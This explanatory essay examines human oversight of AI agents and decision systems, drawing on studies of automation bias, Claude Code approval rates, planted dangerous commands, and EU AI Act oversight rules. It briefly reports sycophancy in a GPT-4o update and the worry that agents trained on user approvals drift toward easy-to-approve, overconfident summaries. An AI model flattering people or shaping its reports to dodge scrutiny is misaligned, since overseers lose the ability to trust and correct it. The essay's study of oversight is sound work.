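Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a similar pattern in his experiments. AI that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, was associated with growing reliance. When it later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Neither his participants nor the Polish doctors were supervising agents, but a similar loss of ability would matter for anyone who has to take over from an agent.

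### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues draw on findings like these to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents wears down the skills and attention needed to supervise them. They add that if companies train agents on users' approvals, including those of tired users, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Such output would encourage even less scrutiny. The researchers have not observed this loop, but OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o involved a similar mechanism, since training on users' ratings can reward answers that please them.

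One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better logs and explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that a tired person may not read them and that no interface can give her a break or a colleague to share the work.

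They also reject the idea that agents will soon be reliable enough to need little supervision. This argument needs to distinguish the quality of supervision from the amount of harm. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches half of them, so five get through. If a better agent makes only two, but the supervisor has become too inattentive to catch either, supervision has failed completely, yet only two mistakes get through. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are and whether anyone can still repair the damage.

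### What developers' data show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This suggests that many people click without reading, but it does not prove it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a careless user who refuses 30 at random and on average catches only about one dangerous request.

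Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures when it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% suggests that an approval button does not ensure careful review.

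Users are much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic's earlier study of how people use Claude Code gives mixed evidence on whether users gradually stop paying attention. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

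This is plausible, but interruptions would probably increase even if experienced users were no more attentive. A person who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption, while someone who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Users also interrupted for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the figures do not measure how many mistakes users missed.

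OpenAI reports that, over six months, more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. It concludes that agents still need considerable steering to succeed. The figure doesn't show that every intervention was necessary, because a researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted. It also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the hardest to supervise.

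These data support Mitchell and colleagues' criticism of permission requests but are little evidence that users have stopped supervising. They do not test the claim about skill loss. Testing it would require following the same people for months and measuring how well they catch mistakes. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so habit or fatigue explains it better than lost expertise.

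### Editing the plan and checking each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether an agent does better work when people are more involved. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table gives the share of correct results for three of the tasks and the average for all six.

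| Task | Fully automatic | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involvement helped when it let people act on the part that was wrong. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Users who could edit the plan could split the step, although few ended up with the right result. In the trip task, users who checked the agent's actions could reject the wrong itinerary. When the plan was already sound, as in the alarm task, editing made it worse. Involvement brought no reliable improvement overall,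 and more involved participants found the work more demanding.

He and colleagues also found that involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent. Many participants trusted plans that looked reasonable but contained flaws. However, the measure is rather harsh. Participants who trusted the plan for paying the credit card bill were wrong by this measure because the plan counted as flawed, although the fully automatic agent carried out the task correctly 78% of the time. Even tasks with top-rated plans failed a third of the time.

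Newer models probably write better plans, so users would have fewer flaws to fix and their edits would be more likely to make a plan worse. He and colleagues recommend adapting the user's involvement to the task and the person. The agent might only need to ask the receptionist how to decide which patients are urgent, then show her the finished schedule.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect possible remedies from research on automation, psychology and HCI, and add a few of their own. Some of the remedies are for agent developers and others are for organisations that use agents. The table applies their six categories to the clinic.

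| Remedy | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The receptionist marks the urgent patients before she sees the agent's schedule. | It takes time, and users may dislike it. |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent moves check-ups freely but presents all urgent cases together for approval. | Someone has to define "urgent". |
| Monitoring the supervision | The clinic plants a wrong booking to see whether she catches it. | It can become workplace surveillance. |
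| Training and practice | She makes one day's bookings each month without the agent. | The clinic gives up some of the time it hoped to save. |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks, and colleagues share the reviewing. | A small clinic may have nobody else. |
| Role design | Her manager stops judging her by how many bookings she processes. | Speed may be why the clinic bought the agent. |

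Choosing which decisions to put to a person looks especially promising, given how differently Claude Code users treat plans and permission requests. It also fits the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, an agent able to rearrange the whole calendar could still leave the urgent cases to the receptionist.

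Planted errors would test most directly whether supervision works, as they did with Anthropic's testers. Indirect signs, such as the time spent on each review, are easier to misread. If a clinic measured that time, a supervisor might learn to leave the page open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies but did not test any combination on people who supervise agents. The evidence for deliberate friction is mixed, since making doctors decide before they saw an AI's advice did not protect them when the AI malfunctioned.

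### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who supervised a chatbot called ALA as part of their ordinary jobs. On the course, 159 students solved exercises with ALA's help. Each week, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how ALA should have behaved. The conversations had already ended, so the tutors could not stop a mistake as it happened. Reviewers of long agent records are often in the same position.

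After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive and said they could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The feedback did not yet affect ALA, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. The tutors also felt cut off from the students, whom they had taken the job to help. They had few complaints about their workload or how much freedom they had.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. One was to rewrite ALA's standing instructions using the tutors' feedback, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

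| Change | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors chose what to review by criteria such as length. | They valued the control and found the work more stimulating, but still repetitive. |
| Peer sharing | Tutors posted conversations for the others to discuss. | It created a sense of community. |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their reviews. | It was welcome, but they wanted comments sooner and more often. |
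| Save for later | Tutors set conversations aside. | They said little about it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. |
| Student messaging | Tutors sent messages to the student concerned. | They could respond to particular problems, but students could not reply. |
| Change to ALA | ALA's instructions took account of the tutors' feedback. | Tutors saw that feedback could matter, but wanted regular updates. |

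The questionnaire results partly matched what the tutors said. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the other reported no difference. But all but one rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, despite their praise for peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made tutors notice how little contact the job provided.

The study can't establish how much each change contributed because the researchers introduced all six together, had no comparison group and observed the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when tutors were probably busier. They studied how tutors experienced the work but not whether tutors caught more of ALA's mistakes, and tutors may enjoy reviewing more without doing it better. Some tutors liked learning from ALA's answers, but the researchers warn that people who learn from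 a system may become less able to judge it independently.

After the changes, tutors still didn't know whether their feedback was improving ALA, because they couldn't tell from one update in a semester what any particular comment had achieved. Reporting the effect of each comment would require both a better screen and a teaching team that acted on feedback regularly.

The tutors also disagreed about what ALA was supposed to do. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and the opposite in another. The interface could help tutors find and discuss such contradictions, but the teaching team still had to decide how much help a student should receive. Until it did, a tutor could not say whether ALA had given too much away.

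## Colleagues, affected people and responsibility for errors

The tutors could not judge whether ALA had revealed too much until the teaching team decided how much help students should receive. No change to the screen could have settled that question. Other problems that look like faults in a model or its explanations also begin elsewhere in an organisation, and they are easy to miss in a study of one person using one system.

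### An accurate firewall tool that analysts ignored

A firewall controls which traffic can enter a network through numbered openings called ports. People open ports for particular jobs and forget to close them, which leaves a way in for attackers. A technology company built an AI system to help security analysts with this problem. The system was accurate and explained its decisions, but hardly anyone used it.

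In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI: the journey so far*, Upol Ehsan describes how a company hired him to find out why its analysts were ignoring an AI system. He interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and found that the analysts feared being blamed, and possibly losing their jobs, if the AI was wrong. They also had no legitimate way to contest its recommendations, so the safest course was to ignore it. The team's director had expected the solution to be a better model or better-written explanations.

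The analysts wanted to see what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations. Once the system showed them this, Ehsan writes, engagement "shot through the roof".

This is the designer's own account, and it gives no usage figures from before or after the change. Ehsan also ran design sessions with the people involved, who may have liked the tool more because they had helped to shape it. Greater use doesn't show that the analysts closed the right ports, either. His diagnosis is still plausible, and an ordinary experiment on explanations would probably have missed it, because participants in those experiments can't lose their jobs over a wrong answer.

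Security tools can go unused because people fear blame, but also because they cannot understand the tools' explanations. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a tool for classifying source code whose users had little AI expertise and could not make sense of explanations from SHAP and similar software. Showing those analysts what their colleagues had done might have helped, but they also needed explanations they could understand.

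### Who did what, when and why

*Social transparency* means showing users who did what with an AI system's earlier recommendations, and when and why they did it. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea in four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. As Ehsan and Riedl point out, social transparency requires no change to the model. It can therefore be used with a simple model or an opaque one.

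The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems. Each imagined being a salesperson pricing software for a client. An AI system recommended $100 and listed the factors behind this price. Participants named a price, rated their confidence, and then saw three records of how colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. Each record gave the colleague's name, picture and job title, the date, a comment, whether the colleague had followed the AI, and whether the sale had succeeded. In one, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer.

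| | Before seeing colleagues' records | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. When participants ranked the four kinds of information, they put what colleagues had done and why well ahead of who those colleagues were and when they had done it.

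The client was imaginary, so nobody can say whether $73.80 was a better price than $110.70. The researchers also wrote the records, and different records might have pushed prices up. The prices ended up much closer together, which could mean that people had all learned something useful or that they had copied the same colleagues. Only eight of the 29 participants were sellers. Ehsan and colleagues describe their findings as "formative instead of evaluative", meaning they can guide a design but do not show that it works. Three years later, Ehsan and Riedl wrote that social context can help people make better decisions, a stronger claim than this study supports.

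The interviews suggest why such records might matter. Some records gave participants information the model lacked, such as how the pandemic had affected an earlier sale. Others made them feel able to disagree with it. Most participants said their employers required them to use AI, and rejecting its output often meant extra reports and a manual review. A security analyst said that knowing a colleague had made a similar choice "distributes the risk".

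This makes it safer for an analyst to reject bad advice, but also to repeat a colleague's mistake. If two analysts leave the same port open, each may escape blame even though the attacker gets in. Participants worried that people would follow the majority or defer to someone senior.

Participants also worried about surveillance. A record that helps investigators after an attack can also help a manager monitor staff, and a seller's failed deal might stay visible to everyone for years. Some participants suggested showing only job titles, but this would make it harder to ask the colleague what happened. Most of the sellers welcomed full visibility, while many participants from healthcare and government services had reservations.

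The records also take work to maintain. Busy people have little reason to write comments that mainly help others, and a long list of comments takes time to read. An update to the model can make old comments misleading, so Ehsan and colleagues recommend marking where the system has changed.

### When colleagues' verdicts help

Three randomised experiments with online participants tested the effect of seeing another person's verdict, which is one part of social transparency. In the first, reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave everyone advice, which was right for 15 of the reviews. Some participants also saw a verdict from someone who had judged the reviews without AI. Depending on the group, these second opinions agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

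People who saw second opinions accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not detectably change. With 15 right answers and five wrong ones, rejecting an extra 5% of the right answers cancels out catching an extra 15% of the wrong ones. Second opinions also made people slower, and more confident when they were correct.

The second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. This suggests that the opinion's content mattered more than its source.

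In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't, although Lu and colleagues tried to compare the people who asked with similar people who saw no second opinions.

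These second opinions came without the reasons or records of outcomes that the people interviewed about social transparency had valued most, and the participants in the experiments had no career at stake. The experiments therefore do not refute Ehsan's account of the firewall tool, but they show that seeing someone else's decision may not make people more accurate.

A record on a screen might also replace a conversation. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop the expertise they need for oversight partly by dealing with one another. AI output that looks certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. Her essay proposes a theory without testing it, but the risk seems real for social transparency too. An analyst who reads "port needed for payroll" might not call the person who wrote it, and so might not learn that payroll moved to another system last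 month.

### Bringing in people the first design left out

Social transparency shows users what other users did, but it leaves out people who never use the system themselves, such as the patients or loan applicants it affects. Ehsan and Riedl recommend looking for such omissions with critical technical practice, which the AI researcher Phil Agre described in 1997. Practitioners identify a field's core assumptions, notice what those assumptions neglect, make it central and build technology around it.

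Their example is a hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists read scans. A poor order might delay a report or leave an emergency patient waiting. Agre's method could work like this:

1. The designers identify an assumption, such as that a good explanation persuades radiologists to accept the AI's order.
2. They notice what this leaves out. The order will sometimes be wrong, and a radiologist may have good reason to doubt it.
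3. They make reasonable scepticism a goal of the design.
4. They build a list that supports it. For example, the list could show what the system did not know about each patient and let a radiologist move a scan up.

The designers still need to find out what the people involved want. In *participatory design*, radiologists would help decide what the list is for, instead of only commenting on a finished version. In *value-sensitive design*, designers use exercises such as discussion cards to examine whose values a system affects and where those values conflict. Ehsan and Riedl would ask about tensions between the hospital's administrators, the insurance industry and the radiologists.

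Suppose the administrators want every report finished by its deadline, while the emergency doctors want the most urgent scans read first. A routine scan that is ten minutes from its deadline and a scan of a possible brain bleed cannot both be first on the list. Explaining the list's order will not resolve this conflict, because the hospital has to choose which goal comes first. The patients have the most at stake, and the designers would have to find a way to include them too.

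### Cost, token participation and missing evidence

Designing with users takes time. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students spent six months taking part in the work of a company's security team. They built three tools with the analysts, all based on language models.

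One tool helped analysts write searches of security records. The first version relied mainly on examples from a supplier's website and produced poor searches. It also had no separate place for details of the alert under investigation, so it filled in generic or invented values. The researchers added examples from the analysts' own investigations and a box for the alert details. Analysts then said they used the tool more often and that it disrupted their work less.

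The analysts had been too busy to supply many examples until their director told them to. Another tool, which looked for devices that had stopped reporting to the supplier's security platform, needed automatic access to internal data. The company's AI governance team had not approved this, so analysts still had to supply the data by hand. Both cases show why Ehsan and Riedl warn that such projects need support at several levels of an organisation, as well as time and money.

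Participation can also be token, meaning that an organisation consults people only after making the decisions that matter to them. A hospital might buy a scan-ordering system that cannot account for a phone call from an emergency doctor, then invite radiologists to comment on its colours. The tutors who reviewed ALA's conversations spent six weeks writing feedback that did not yet affect ALA. One way to recognise this is to ask what the participants changed and whether they could have stopped the project.

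There is also little evidence about outcomes. Hahn and colleagues' study had 18 participants at one company, several of whom praised the tools. One new recruit regularly began investigations with the tool for analysing an incident's cause. However, the paper gives no usage counts, and the researchers did not test whether analysts worked faster or missed fewer attacks. Neither this study nor Ehsan's firewall case compares participatory design with a cheaper method, such as a few think-aloud sessions. A hospital group could make that comparison by introducing a jointly designed list at randomly chosen sites and an ordinary one at the others, then measuring how long urgent patients wait.

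### Who takes the blame

The firewall analysts expected to take the blame for a system they had little power to challenge. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, meaning a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

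A column in The Observer applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

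The driver was at fault, so a person in a moral crumple zone can deserve some blame. Elish's concern is whether people are blamed in proportion to the control they had. Uber chose how the car would respond to obstacles and how it would monitor its drivers, while the driver could only watch the road and brake. Punishing her does not correct the company's choices.

Laws that require human oversight can create moral crumple zones. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people usually cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He also found that because the policies assume people can, governments may keep using flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. Requiring oversight makes the algorithm look safe and shifts responsibility to the employee who signs off its output.

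Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case. *Mind the Gap!* (2023) raises a related concern that explanations can give an appearance of accountability and so lend authority to a system's owners.

Automation bias and the decline of attention among people who supervise agents both support Green's first point, but they do not justify abolishing human review. Even an inattentive reviewer catches some errors, and removing the loan officer would leave the bank with the same flawed model and nobody to reverse its mistakes.

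Review can also bring in facts that testing the model could not. If the nurse appeals with a letter from her employer, the loan officer needs time to read it and the authority to act on it. He doesn't have to be better than the model at predicting who will repay. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to routine approval of every output than to reviews where somebody presents new evidence. But many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, so the bank still has to look for the same error in other applicants' records.

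*Contestability* is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. An explanation helps if it gives them something to act on. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) includes the possibility of action in its definition of meaningful transparency. If the bank told the nurse exactly how its model worked but had no procedure for correcting her file, the decision would be transparent, but she could not contest it.

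### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains rules on oversight and explanation for high-risk systems. An amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the main duties for these systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

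Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things an overseer must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. The table lists these alongside results from experiments on similar abilities.

| What an overseer must be able to do | What people did in experiments |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that an AI for classifying heart sounds had become less reliable. |
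| Remain aware of automation bias | When the heart-sound AI was always wrong, people who had decided before seeing its advice still ended up agreeing with it on almost half of the recordings. |
| Interpret the output correctly | People with only a SHAP chart recognised 28.7% of the questions it could not answer. People who had practised with a corrective chatbot recognised 65.7%. |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | With the most helpful explanations, students corrected 47.5% of an AI's wrong answers to law-school questions. |
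| Intervene or stop the system safely | Only 13.6% of hired testers refused a dangerous command from a coding agent. |

None of these experiments tested compliance with the Act, and most participants were not trained overseers. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Such overseers may well do better than the participants did, and the results with the corrective chatbot show that practice can help.

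Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider could supply a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without finding out whether anyone uses them successfully. An organisation could test this by planting errors, provided it also gave overseers enough time and did not punish them for justified refusals. Even with a prominent "reject" button, the firewall analysts could still have been afraid to press it.

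For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This may reduce mistakes if the two judge independently, but the second person may copy the first person's answer if they can see it.

### What an affected person may ask

Article 86 gives people like the nurse the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

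It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems and had a start date of 2 August 2026. However, it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for deciding this are in the postponed chapter. An applicant may therefore struggle to use it before December 2027.

Article 86 does not itself entitle the nurse to a new decision. To seek one, she would have to use the bank's complaints procedure or another law, such as the EU's data-protection rules, which let people contest certain fully automated decisions.

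The content of the explanation matters too. Suppose the bank replies that its model rated her as high risk, that the loan officer relied on the rating, and that the main elements of the decision were her income and employment record. This might satisfy Article 86, though courts may demand more. But she would not learn that the model had counted four months of unpaid leave as unemployment. People often assume that the factors named in an explanation are the ones they should change, so she might look for a better-paid job. To contest the refusal, she would need to see what the bank had recorded about those four months and know who could correct it.
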